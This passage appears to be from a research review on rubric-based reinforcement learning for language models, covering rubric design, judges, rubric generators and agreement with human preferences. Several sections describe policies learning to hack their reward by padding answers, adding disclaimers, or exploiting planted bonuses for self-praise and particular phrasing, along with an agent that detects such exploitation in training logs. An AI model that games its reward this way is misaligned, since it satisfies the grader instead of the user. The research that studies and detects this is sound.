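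This may be because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. In an automatic classification of 12,956 criteria, this kind carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Only 8.6 percent depended on the absence of something bad, such as a false statement. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6 percent of the first kind to 42.5 percent, but slipped from 51.6 to 49.6 percent on the second. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, probably because a sentence advising the reader to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer.

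About half of the rubrics' weight was for specific assertions, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A policy earns this credit only if it gets the fact right, so the rubrics did reward correctness in a way. But they deducted almost nothing for false claims made alongside the correct one. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a rubric writer can list what a good answer should contain, but can hardly list every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

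The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Among answers to the same requests at different points in training, those that met more of the "contains something" criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), to make more claims (0.44) and to make more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false did not correlate with meeting these criteria. This is consistent with the policy making more mistakes because it said more, but confirming that would require an experiment that changed the balance of the rubrics.

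The comparison without rubrics also wasn't fully neutral. Before giving an overall score, the models rated each answer on five qualities, two of which, conciseness and relevance, penalize padding. They were also instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. In effect, this was a general rubric that emphasized what the request-specific ones had left out. Someone who wanted a thorough reference on their condition might have preferred the longer answers. The fall in factual correctness, which all three models reported, is harder to attribute to the choice of criteria.

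The same policy declined much less on HealthBench questions. Its overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41, and without rubrics the panel preferred the original model in about 57 percent of the pairs that had a clear winner. Mahmoud and colleagues connect this with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, where 22.5 percent of the weight depends on the absence of something bad. But the policy hadn't trained on those rubrics, so their balance can't explain why its answers declined less when judged without rubrics. A likelier reason is that the answers grew less on these questions, to 1.7 times their original length rather than 2.8 times.

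In science, the policy trained with the strong judge came closest to the original model, but it still won only 37.6 percent of the comparisons made without rubrics. The strong judge roughly halved the overall decline in medicine and reduced it from 1.65 to 0.31 points in science. Better judging therefore helped a lot even though judging wasn't the main problem, perhaps because a lenient judge also gives credit for vague padding. Each combination of subject and judge had only one training run, so some of these differences could be chance, and models did all the judging in place of people.

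### Planting a known bias

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows an answer's true quality, and the judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell when exploitation began or what caused it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adding a single known bias. Its test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise, and a particular format. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the ordinary score separately.

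Qwen3-4B was trained with each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a collection of requests with detailed instructions. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the ordinary score stalled or fell. In the other two it did not, probably because the feature that earned the bonus was too rare in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that already appears in some samples.

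Some biases took much longer to appear than others. To find out why, Wang and colleagues calculated an odds ratio for each bias over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation had begun. A ratio above 1 means that good answers were more likely than poor ones to contain the feature.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
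| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each dataset, the policy found a bias sooner if the favored feature tended to accompany good answers. This makes sense because training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including parts that didn't contribute to its success. There were only six runs, but if the pattern holds, policies will often first exploit features that look harmless, such as length or headings. After finding a bias, the policy usually exploited it quickly. The required format spread more slowly, and Qwen3-4B produced it only 66 percent of the time even when asked, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features.

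The damage showed on some benchmarks but not others. Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, the policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, about the same as the 10.3 before training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences that the policy learned to satisfy.

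They also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of exploitation. It reads the requests, answers, rubrics and total scores, but isn't given the planted bias or the ordinary judge's assessments. It compares early answers with late ones to guess what changed, then narrows down when the change began. The best version found all six cases, and its estimates of when exploitation began were off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six. The comparison covers only runs with exploitation, so it can't show how often the agent raises false alarms. A strong bonus for a single feature is also easier to spot than the mixture of weak preferences in a real judge.

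### Why errors at the top matter most

No rubric is free of errors, and *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues mathematically that errors at the top of the scale do the most harm. In theory, training with a reward r and a penalty of strength β for drifting away from the original model multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

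Suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. After training, about 63 percent of the policy's responses come from the top tenth of the reward's ranking and less than 1 percent come from the lower half, so mistakes in ranking the lower half hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reward can get most of the ranking wrong and still train the policy almost as well as a perfect one, as long as it ranks the top 10 percent correctly.

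They describe the danger as failing to distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones. This is a real problem for rubrics, since both may meet every criterion. But their formula weights an error by the score a response receives, not by its true quality, so the worst error is giving a top score to a poor response, such as the padded Lisbon plan.

To improve rubrics at the top, Zhang and colleagues score a pool of strong models' responses with the current rubric, take the two that score highest, and ask GPT-4.1 what distinguishes them. The differences become new or sharper criteria, and the process repeats. All of this happens before training, like the repairs that RRD and Rubricon make. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy to Qwen3-8B, a stronger model:

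| Rubric | General | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the request alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good responses | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of great responses | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined with four great pairs from a range of models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The number and quality of the pairs both seem to matter. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to pick the winners, so that differences in preferences between writer and judge wouldn't confuse the result. The win rates therefore measure how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences to a policy. The score on HealthBench, where physicians set the standard, also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351.

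### Adding criteria while the policy trains

People writing a rubric before training can't anticipate everything the policy will do. Mahmoud and colleagues list updating the rubric during training among the next steps for research, and several groups have done this. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria based on differences between two answers to the same request, one from the current policy and the other from either the original model or the policy one step earlier.

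At each step, OpenAI's o3-mini examines eight such pairs for every request, along with the existing rubric, and writes new weighted criteria for differences the rubric doesn't cover. Merging duplicates leaves about eight new criteria. One of the paper's examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The original rubric only requires the answer to mention that limewater turns milky, so an answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility gets the same score as one that adds a useful remark about the test. Comparing the two could lead to a criterion on relevance. Unlike the rubrics in the medical experiment, the new criteria often target padding, for instance by requiring that a response avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration."

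Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday requests with human-written rubrics, then on the same requests with various additions. One addition was the universal criterion from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. The figures are win rates, and the middle column is adjusted for length.

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted | Arena-Hard |
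|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| With the universal criterion | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| With new criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| With new criteria from comparisons with the original model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| With new criteria from comparisons with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Much of the large rise from 46.4 to 55.0 disappears when the benchmark adjusts for length. On the adjusted measure, human-written rubrics brought no gain over the untrained model. One fixed criterion against padding scored 30.3, about the same as the 30.4 for criteria drawn from comparisons with the previous step, though comparisons with the original model did a little better. The new criteria have a clearer advantage on Arena-Hard. They also slightly improved training on expert science and math questions, where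 accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.2 to 38.1 percent.

The human-written criteria stay in the rubric throughout and are the main thing that keeps it tied to the request. Nothing checks the criteria added to them. Rezaei and colleagues prove that the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric limits the error in each training update, so adding missing criteria should help. But the proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs there. As in RubricCraft, a model still has to guess which differences matter to the requester.

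*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to research reports, which a model writes by searching the web and citing what it finds. Before training, GPT-4.1 reads search results about each question and writes a rubric that stays in use throughout training. At every step, GPT-4.1 also reads a group of the policy's reports and the searches behind them, then writes positive criteria for useful content that only some reports contain and negative criteria for bad habits. For example, a policy may copy passages word for word from its sources, because a copied sentence always matches its citation. A negative criterion can penalize this copying as soon as it appears.

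The system keeps the rubric short by dropping any added criterion on which all reports score the same and keeping those whose scores vary most. It doesn't select for relevance, so a criterion about a trivial difference can stay in the rubric if its scores vary enough. The permanent criteria reduce this problem because they come from the question and from outside evidence about it.

Search modestly improved the fixed rubrics. After 500 training steps, the average score on four benchmarks was 54.8 with general criteria, 55.6 with rubrics GPT-4.1 wrote without search, and 56.7 with rubrics based on search. In a longer comparison, removing the changing criteria lowered scores by up to 2 points. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the finished model's average from 53.9 to 65.6, so most of the improvement probably didn't depend on changing the rubric.

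Shao and colleagues also noticed that the runs with the highest training reward didn't always do best on the benchmarks, although within a single run, reward and benchmark scores usually rose together. They suspect that some policies had learned the preferences of the training judge, and that the benchmarks' rubrics emphasized things that their own didn't.

### Training the rubric generator too

In both of these systems, the model that writes new criteria stays the same while the policy improves. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, train the two together. A single base model plays both roles, with a separate set of adjustable weights for each. At every step it writes several answers to a request and several complete rubrics, and a judge scores every answer on every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score. A rubric's reward has four equal parts:

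- how widely its scores for the answers differ
- how different its criteria are from one another
- how similar it is to a rubric written in advance for the same request
- how much the policy's answers improve, according to that earlier rubric, when the policy revises them using the new one

Here the generator writes new rubrics at every step rather than in response to a particular event. As the policy improves, the generator has to find finer distinctions to keep earning the first part of its reward. The last two parts keep it tied to the earlier rubric. To see what this tie contributes, Ding and colleagues also trained a version without it, in which the generator's own rubric measured the improvement. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench conversations and used RaR-Medicine, a second set of medical questions, and FollowBench to test whether the gains carried over. The first two columns give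 the percentage of available points, and the last gives the percentage of responses that met every constraint.

| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Imitation only | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Imitation, then fixed rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| Imitation, then changing rubrics with the tie | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| Imitation, then changing rubrics without the tie | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

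Without the tie, the policy kept most of its gain on the kind of question it had trained on and did far worse than the original model elsewhere. The full method worked best, but the table doesn't establish why. The losses without the tie don't show that the generator had drifted away from what people want, because the fixed rubrics, which couldn't drift, led to almost the same losses, and some of the damage came from the imitation stage before reinforcement learning began.

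Each result comes from one run, which can matter a lot. When Ding and colleagues tried the method of Rezaei and colleagues, it scored only 8.0 on HealthBench Hard with the 4-billion-parameter model but 37.7 with an 8-billion-parameter one, close to the 38.3 for fixed rubrics. The tie also depends on having a good rubric for every training request in advance. If that rubric omits the staircases in Lisbon, the last two parts of the reward don't encourage the generator to add them. On RubricBench's difficult pairs, the trained 4-billion-parameter generator's rubrics identified the preferred response 51.9 percent of the time, up from 48.9, so it had learned little about what annotators prefer.

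*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a system that writes a new rubric for each group of answers. The generator first reads the request and all the sampled answers, so any difference among them can become a criterion. The generator's reward is higher when its criteria divide the group more evenly. Each criterion scores p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that meet it, and the reward is the weighted average of these scores. With four Lisbon tours, a criterion scores 0.25 if two tours meet it, about 0.19 if only one does, and 0 if all or none do.

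This formula doesn't account for which side of the division is better. If the judge reversed every verdict, the reward would be the same, and the policy would learn to write the worse tours. To correct this, DynamicRubric adds a second reward based on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses to each request. The generator writes its rubric from the policy's answers without seeing the ranked responses, and the system then checks whether the rubric puts those responses in Nectar's order. Comparing the rubric with a ranking of real answers to the same request is a more direct test than measuring its similarity to another rubric, but the ranking still reflects the preferences of whoever made it.

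The ranked responses mattered less than one would expect from this argument. Averaged over six preference datasets, the generator's accuracy was 58.1 percent with both rewards, 56.9 percent without the ranked responses, and 52.7 percent without the reward for dividing the group. Presumably a model asked for quality criteria rarely writes ones that favor worse responses, even without ranked responses to guide it.

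Training Qwen3-8B with these rubrics raised its win rate on AlpacaEval from 38.5 to 67.1 percent, while training with fixed rubrics from a generator almost thirty times the size raised it to 58.5 percent. On a newer version of Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 9.0 to 21.0 percent with these rubrics and to 15.7 percent with fixed ones. In a second round of training, a generator updated on the policy's latest answers produced better results on all four writing and chat benchmarks than the generator from the first round. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a rubric generator can become outdated as the policy improves.

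Tencent now uses a model trained this way to answer questions in WeChat's search, which handles tens of millions of requests a day. In a live comparison with the previous model, people searched more, stayed longer and showed more positive behavior, though the company withholds the figures. The previous model was not the same model trained on fixed rubrics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the rubrics. People might also search more and stay longer because the first answer didn't give them what they needed.

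## Whether rubric scores match annotators' preferences

Researchers can test a finished rubric and its judge by asking people which of two answers they prefer, without showing them the rubric, and checking whether the preferred answer also has the higher score. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which it does. Comparing whole answers can reveal a missing or badly weighted criterion, which people can't find by checking the judge's verdicts one criterion at a time.

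### Ties, chance and easy pairs

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that rubrics that score one answer at a time can still produce preferences, because the totals for two answers can be compared. But the totals are often equal. A checklist with four equally weighted items allows only five scores. Suppose its items have nothing to do with quality, and each answer passes each item half the time. Then 27 percent of pairs tie. If ties count as errors, the checklist's accuracy is 36 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip. An accuracy below 50 percent can therefore result from frequent ties rather than from higher scores for worse answers.

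A scorer is sometimes right to give two responses the same score, since two flat tours of Lisbon can be equally good. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with requests such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A scorer does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the differences among the correct answers. In the rest of the benchmark, the scorer has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing is right 25 percent of the time.

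Accuracy also depends on how different the answers are. For *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), people and a judge model scored 2,830 pairs against the same rubrics and favored the same answer in 97.5 percent of them. They favored opposite answers in only nine of the 72 mismatches, and the other 63 involved ties. But the answers differed greatly in quality, with people giving the better ones an average of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the worse ones 0.12.

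Gunjal and colleagues also used unequal pairs to test judges of several sizes. They had OpenAI's o3 write a worse copy of each of 3,027 clinician-approved medical answers, for example by removing a safety warning or replacing specific advice with generalities. People then confirmed the copies were worse. Each judge rated every answer from 1 to 10, with and without a rubric. Rubrics raised accuracy for judges of every size, and raised it most for the smallest. Rubrics based on reference answers helped more than those written without them.

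This test is easier than choosing between two natural answers. A damaged copy is mostly the same as the approved answer, so the judge rarely has to weigh one strength against another. If the reference answer was the approved answer, the rubric would have listed some of the facts that o3 removed. A pair counted as correct only if the approved answer got the higher rating, so ties counted as errors. Some of the gain may therefore come from breaking ties rather than correcting wrong preferences, though breaking ties is still useful in training.

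### The ceiling set by disagreement

When people disagree about which answer is better, no score can match all of them. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement for long research reports. They collected 5,651 pairs of reports, each pair answering the same query, and had three experts from a pool of 16 choose the better report in each pair, with no ties allowed. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4 percent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 percent of the pairs. Random choices would have given 50 and 25 percent.

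The researchers then trained a rubric generator with GRPO, mainly rewarding it when its rubric gave the preferred report the higher score. Its accuracy on held-out pairs was 65.7 percent. Lv and colleagues treat the experts' 71.4 percent as a practical upper bound and conclude that the remaining errors mostly come from ambiguous pairs.

However, the 71.4 percent figure measures agreement between individual experts, while the generator's accuracy is measured against the majority vote of three experts. A majority vote is less noisy than a single expert's vote, so a score could match it more often. How much more often depends on how the experts' disagreements are distributed across the pairs being compared.

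If every pair has a better report and each expert independently picks it with a probability of 0.827, two experts agree 71.4 percent of the time (0.827² + 0.173²). A scorer that always identified the better report would then match the majority in 92 percent of pairs. Two experts would also agree 71.4 percent of the time if 43 percent of pairs had an obvious winner and the experts chose at random in the rest. In that case, no scorer could be expected to match the majority in more than 71.4 percent of pairs.

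The two assumptions also predict about the same number of unanimous pairs, so the published agreement figures don't show which is more accurate. Experts agreed more on law than on the arts, which suggests that some pairs were harder than others and that the real ceiling is somewhere in between. The generator may be anywhere from 6 to more than 20 points below that ceiling.

In the same test, general rubrics written by people reached only 48.8 percent. GPT-5 reached 60.3 percent when it rated each report without a rubric and 60.8 percent with a rubric it had written for the query. With roughly 565 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so GPT-5's own rubrics made no measurable difference. The test included only the two best reports for each query, which made the choice harder for both experts and models.

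### Accuracy and usefulness in training

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* found that a less accurate scorer can be a better reward. On requests with explicit constraints, such as FollowBench's, checklists trained a better policy than the reward models ArmoRM and Skywork. The paper also tested the checklist scores on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs for testing reward models. On hard chat questions, the checklists' accuracy was 80.7 percent, compared with 76.8 for ArmoRM and 89.9 for Skywork. Their accuracy was 71.4 percent on safety and 88.5 percent on reasoning, well below both reward models.

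Other researchers have also found that accuracy is a poor guide to how well training will go. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results after training. Malik and colleagues found that their newer benchmark predicted how well a reward model would choose the best of several finished answers, but was less reliable for predicting training results. A reward model built on a different model family from the policy could do much worse in training than its benchmark score suggested.

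*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why a more accurate scorer can be less effective for training. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose one scorer ranks four Lisbon tours correctly but gives them 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73. Another gives the best tour 1.0 and the other three about 0.2, in the wrong order. The first scorer is more accurate, but the second pushes the policy much harder toward the best tour.

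They measure this spread as the reward variance, which is the average squared distance between a score and the mean score, taken over the answers that the policy is likely to write. They prove that the minimum time needed to improve the policy by a given amount grows in proportion to

variance^(−1/3)

so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. They also prove that a perfectly accurate scorer can be arbitrarily slow, while one that misranks almost every pair can be fast if it puts a single excellent answer far above the rest.

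To test this, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM's scores as a stand-in for human preferences. They compressed the scores without changing their order and trained a small policy on the compressed scores. Measured by the original scores, this policy improved more slowly than policies trained on reward models that correctly ranked only 59 to 66 percent of pairs of the policy's own answers. The less accurate models' advantage may not last, because improvement stops sooner with an inaccurate reward and can reverse.

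The experiment also shows why a benchmark can favor the wrong scorer. One reward model had learned only from other models' answers, and another only from answers by the policy at the start of training:

| Reward model learned from | Accuracy on other models' answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| The policy's answers | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |

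A benchmark built from other models' answers would give the first of these a higher score, but Razin and colleagues found that such reward models train policies poorly and tend to cause reward hacking. A rubric's accuracy on published pairs may be just as poor a guide to its accuracy on the answers a policy writes in training.

The proof doesn't fully apply to rubric training. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which enlarges small differences between them. DPO, which the checklist paper used, ignores the size of reward differences, so reward variance can't explain the checklist result.

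The choice of training pairs more likely explains that result. For each scorer, the researchers kept the 40 percent of pairs with the largest score differences. Skywork gave two good sentences containing the word "dense" scores of 33.1 and 8.0, a gap almost as large as the 25.5 points between its scores for a correct Spanish translation and gibberish. The checklist judge gave the two sentences 97.3 and 96.6. The filter could keep such a pair for Skywork and teach the policy an arbitrary preference, while the checklist version would probably drop it. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate their argument, so the examples don't show how often this happens. RewardBench may also have understated the checklists' accuracy, because the researchers wrote the checklists for that test without the sample answers they had used for training.

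Accuracy does still matter. When Lv and colleagues trained a research agent with three kinds of rubric, the most accurate kind gave the best result on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions that a model grades:

| Rubrics used as the reward | Pairwise accuracy | Agent's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| General, written by people | 48.8% | 42.9 |
| Written by GPT-5 for each query | 60.8% | 43.4 |
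| Written by the trained generator | 65.7% | 49.3 |

The agent scored 41.8 before training. Its improvement wasn't proportional to the rubrics' accuracy. GPT-5's rubrics were twelve points more accurate than the general ones but improved the agent's score by only half a point more, while the next five points of accuracy came with a gain of almost six.

### Better models and better answers

Experts' preferences can show that rubric training improved a model without showing that rubric scores identify the better of two answers. When Goel and colleagues had experts compare research plans, the experts preferred the trained model's plans 70 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about 5 points, and expected them to lead to better research outcomes 73 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the plans improved on average.

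The experts' agreement on individual goals was much weaker. If each expert had preferred the trained model's plan with probability 0.7, regardless of the goal, the three experts on each goal would all have chosen it for about 34 of the 100 goals and all rejected it for about 3. The actual numbers were 31 and 2. The trained model's overall advantage alone could explain these unanimous choices, so they aren't evidence that the experts agreed on which goals it had handled better.

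The experts also evaluated an early version of the model, from training step 100. Goel and colleagues chose it because the training judge's scores kept rising after about step 120 while a stronger judge's did not. Plans from later versions contained more unnecessary detail, and no expert compared them.

GRPO needs scores that can rank answers to the same request, which is harder than ranking models by their average scores. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tested both kinds of ranking on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions. It scores a report by averaging four measures: coverage of a question-specific rubric, relevance, and two measures of how well the citations support the claims. Experts ranked three reports at a time, with ties allowed, which gave 600 pairs from six systems. The benchmark's rankings correlated with the experts'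 at 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for individual reports. Excluding one system, whose reports the researchers had reformatted, raised the correlation for systems to 0.70.

On individual pairs of reports, the scores matched an expert's preference 51.6 percent of the time, and two experts matched each other 55.0 percent of the time. Random guessing would match about a third of the time, since either report could win or the two could tie. The experts' figure counts it as a disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other preferred a report. Hwang and colleagues report that giving half credit for these cases raises the figure to 82.9 percent, but even half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5, so they may have given full credit. Either way, many of the experts' disagreements were between a tie and a preference, and few were between opposite preferences.

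In a smaller follow-up, the experts also rated how well each report covered what they expected. The rubric's coverage score matched these ratings in about 60 percent of pairs, but matched the same experts' overall preferences in only about 25 percent, so coverage didn't decide which report they preferred. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's depended more on whether the citations supported the claims, so a single set of weights can't match both.

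### Reading the same request

Annotators need only the request to detect many of a rubric's faults, such as a missing budget limit or a reward for padding. They can also tell whether a score reflects how careful readers understand the request. But they usually work from the same text as the rubric generator, so they can misread it in the same way.

In the study by Lv and colleagues, models wrote the queries from information collected on the web, so there was no requester whose intent could be checked. One query asks for a study of which real cat breed inspired the Cheshire Cat, including the breed's usual coat and eye colors. The experts were instructed to begin by noting the information needs expressed in the query, including the intended audience. The rubric generator was likewise prompted to infer an ideal answer "directly from the query". If the experts and the generator make the same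 wrong guess about the audience, the rubric's measured accuracy goes up.

Such guesses are often necessary. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) finds that popular benchmarks are full of requests that leave out relevant context, and argues that this makes their conclusions less reliable. It proposes adding possible follow-up questions and answers to these requests, so that annotators and models judge a response for the same stated situation. This removes the ambiguity, but the invented situation may not be the requester's.

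For the Lisbon request, the annotators and the rubric generator might all favor the flat tour, even if this couple was looking forward to the castle. More annotators would probably make the same assumption.

Hwang and colleagues came closer to testing this by asking experts to write their own questions and then compare pairs of reports answering them. The benchmark's scores matched the experts' preferences in 57.3 percent of 75 pairs. When experts judged reports on other people's questions in or near their field, the scores matched in 65.0 percent of 60 pairs. With so few pairs, the difference could easily be chance.

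## Whether rubric scores match the requester's own judgment

The person who wrote the Lisbon request knows things that the request doesn't mention, such as the father's knee surgery or how much the couple want to see the castle. An annotator who prefers the flat tour is making a sensible guess without that information.

Such guesses can be poor. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions people said they had expressed in their posts with the labels outside readers and models gave those posts. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) asked annotators to compare answers from the viewpoint of a described user. The annotators chose the same answer as model judges 89.5 percent of the time on the original prompts, but only 50.0 percent on prompts with that user's specific requirements added. The users were personas, so nobody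 could say whether the annotators or the models were right.

Requesters make mistakes too, so their judgment is weak evidence of whether an answer is correct, even though it is the best evidence of what they wanted. Someone who asks for a tour for their parents can tell whether the plan suits them, but probably not whether the café at the third stop opens on Mondays. A patient may be very pleased with a clear, confident answer that gives the wrong dose.

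Researchers often leave the requester out of the evaluation, even when a real one exists. *UpBench* (2025) uses jobs that clients posted, but expert annotators write 5 to 20 criteria for each job, and freelancers evaluate the work against those criteria.

### People rating answers to their own requests

Only a few studies compare rubric scores with requesters' own judgments. In two discussed earlier, Shen and colleagues used Chatbot Arena users' votes on responses to their own prompts, and Hwang and colleagues used experts' judgments of reports answering their own questions. Neither comparison shows whether the requesters would have chosen the rubrics' criteria.

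*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is a closer match to the question. In this study, 87 people supplied queries from their own ChatGPT histories, along with facts about themselves. For each query, a model wrote one answer that drew on those facts and one that didn't, and the person chose the answer they would prefer to receive. The researchers then tested several ways of predicting the choice on 291 pairs in which the person had found one answer much better:

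| Method | Match with the person's choice |
|---|---|
| Always pick the answer without personal facts | 55.0% |
| Judge without a rubric | 58.1% |
| Judge with a rubric | 59.6% |
| Rubric criteria with learned weights | 72.8% |

With 291 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points, so the rubric made no measurable difference to the judge. However, the judge applied the same criteria to every query instead of using a rubric specific to each request. A model had derived these criteria, about a dozen in all, from other participants' choices.

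Learning a weight for each criterion helped far more, but part of that gain may come from recognizing which model wrote the answers. Participants tended to prefer the personalized answers from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 and the plain ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Based on the study's figures for each model, always picking the kind of answer that was more popular for that model would match about 64 percent of choices. The two largest learned weights were for more headings and greater length, so requesters apparently share some of the tastes that make annotators' preferences hard to interpret.

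Ten participants also judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. This rate was 73.9 percent where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6 percent where they had called it slightly better. The queries were also old, so some participants may no longer have needed an answer.

### Writing one's own criteria

Requesters could avoid some misreadings by writing the rubric themselves. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool to help people do this. The tool scores a draft rubric against a rubric for rubrics, which covers whether the criteria fit the task, the performance levels are distinct, and the language is descriptive. The user can ask why the draft got its score, why it didn't get a higher one, and what a better version would look like.

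In the main test of rubric writing, 36 people each wrote two rubrics from scratch, one for social media advertisements and one for student speeches. A third of them used iRULER, a third saw unexplained scores on the rubric for rubrics, and a third got an overall score and a general comment. Their rubrics averaged 86.3, 79.7 and 78.4 out of 100, respectively. Participants rated iRULER's feedback as more helpful than the unexplained scores, but they didn't feel significantly more in control.

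These scores came from GPT-4.1, the same model that had given the feedback. Two English tutors checked the model's scoring of essays, but nobody checked its scoring of rubrics. More importantly, the experiment didn't test whether the answers that scored highest on a rubric were the ones its author liked best, which even a clear, well-organized rubric doesn't guarantee.

In a separate experiment, 48 students, again split evenly among the three kinds of feedback, revised essays under a fixed rubric from language teaching. Essays improved on that rubric by 30.8 points for students who used iRULER, 23.8 for those who saw the rubric and scores without explanations, and 16.2 for those who got general comments. The difference between the first two groups wasn't statistically significant on this measure, but it was when the model scored the essays without the rubric. The experiment shows that an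 explained rubric can help people revise, but the criteria weren't the students' own.

In Bai and colleagues' study, only six people went through the whole process of writing a rubric, applying it to a text and revising it, which they did about twice on average. One discovered that a criterion on organization was also picking up grammar, and narrowed it to structure. Another found it exhausting to judge the rubric and the essay at the same time. The study is useful evidence that people notice faults in their own criteria when they apply them, but six volunteers are too few to show how often that happens.

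*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), an earlier study, found that people change their criteria as they grade. Nine practitioners built automatic checks for a system that extracted well-known names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they decided that only most of the items had to be proper nouns. One participant gave some bad grades just to stay consistent with earlier ones.

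The study calls this criteria drift. The setting may partly explain it, since most participants worked on a task the researchers supplied and had no use for the results. But it could plausibly happen in the Lisbon case too. The requester might not think about lunch until one tour includes it, or might drop the one-day limit after seeing how rushed the day would be. A rubric the requester approved before reading any answers would then be out of date, even though nobody had misread anything.

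Two participants also wanted no hashtags in the output but meant different things by it. One wanted the system to ignore "#Nike", while the other wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same check, which looked for the hashtag character and satisfied only the second person. Someone can therefore approve a criterion's wording and still disagree with its results.

A system could also ask the requester questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes ARCANE, which draws out people's unstated preferences in a dialogue and turns these preferences into a rubric that people can update. Asking how far the parents can walk might bring up the knee surgery, but few people would want to be interviewed before every request.

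### Criteria inferred from a person's past

A system can learn from what a person has already written or rated instead of asking them questions. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, used people's Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines. Their generator, PARL, reads some of a person's texts and proposes criteria, then keeps those that the texts consistently meet. They trained it with GRPO, rewarding rubrics that scored the person's real text above models' imitations of it.

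A text passes the test only if it meets every criterion. The table compares the pass rate of people's own texts with that of texts from the most successful imitation method. The last column gives the difference between these two rates for rubrics the generator wrote before training.

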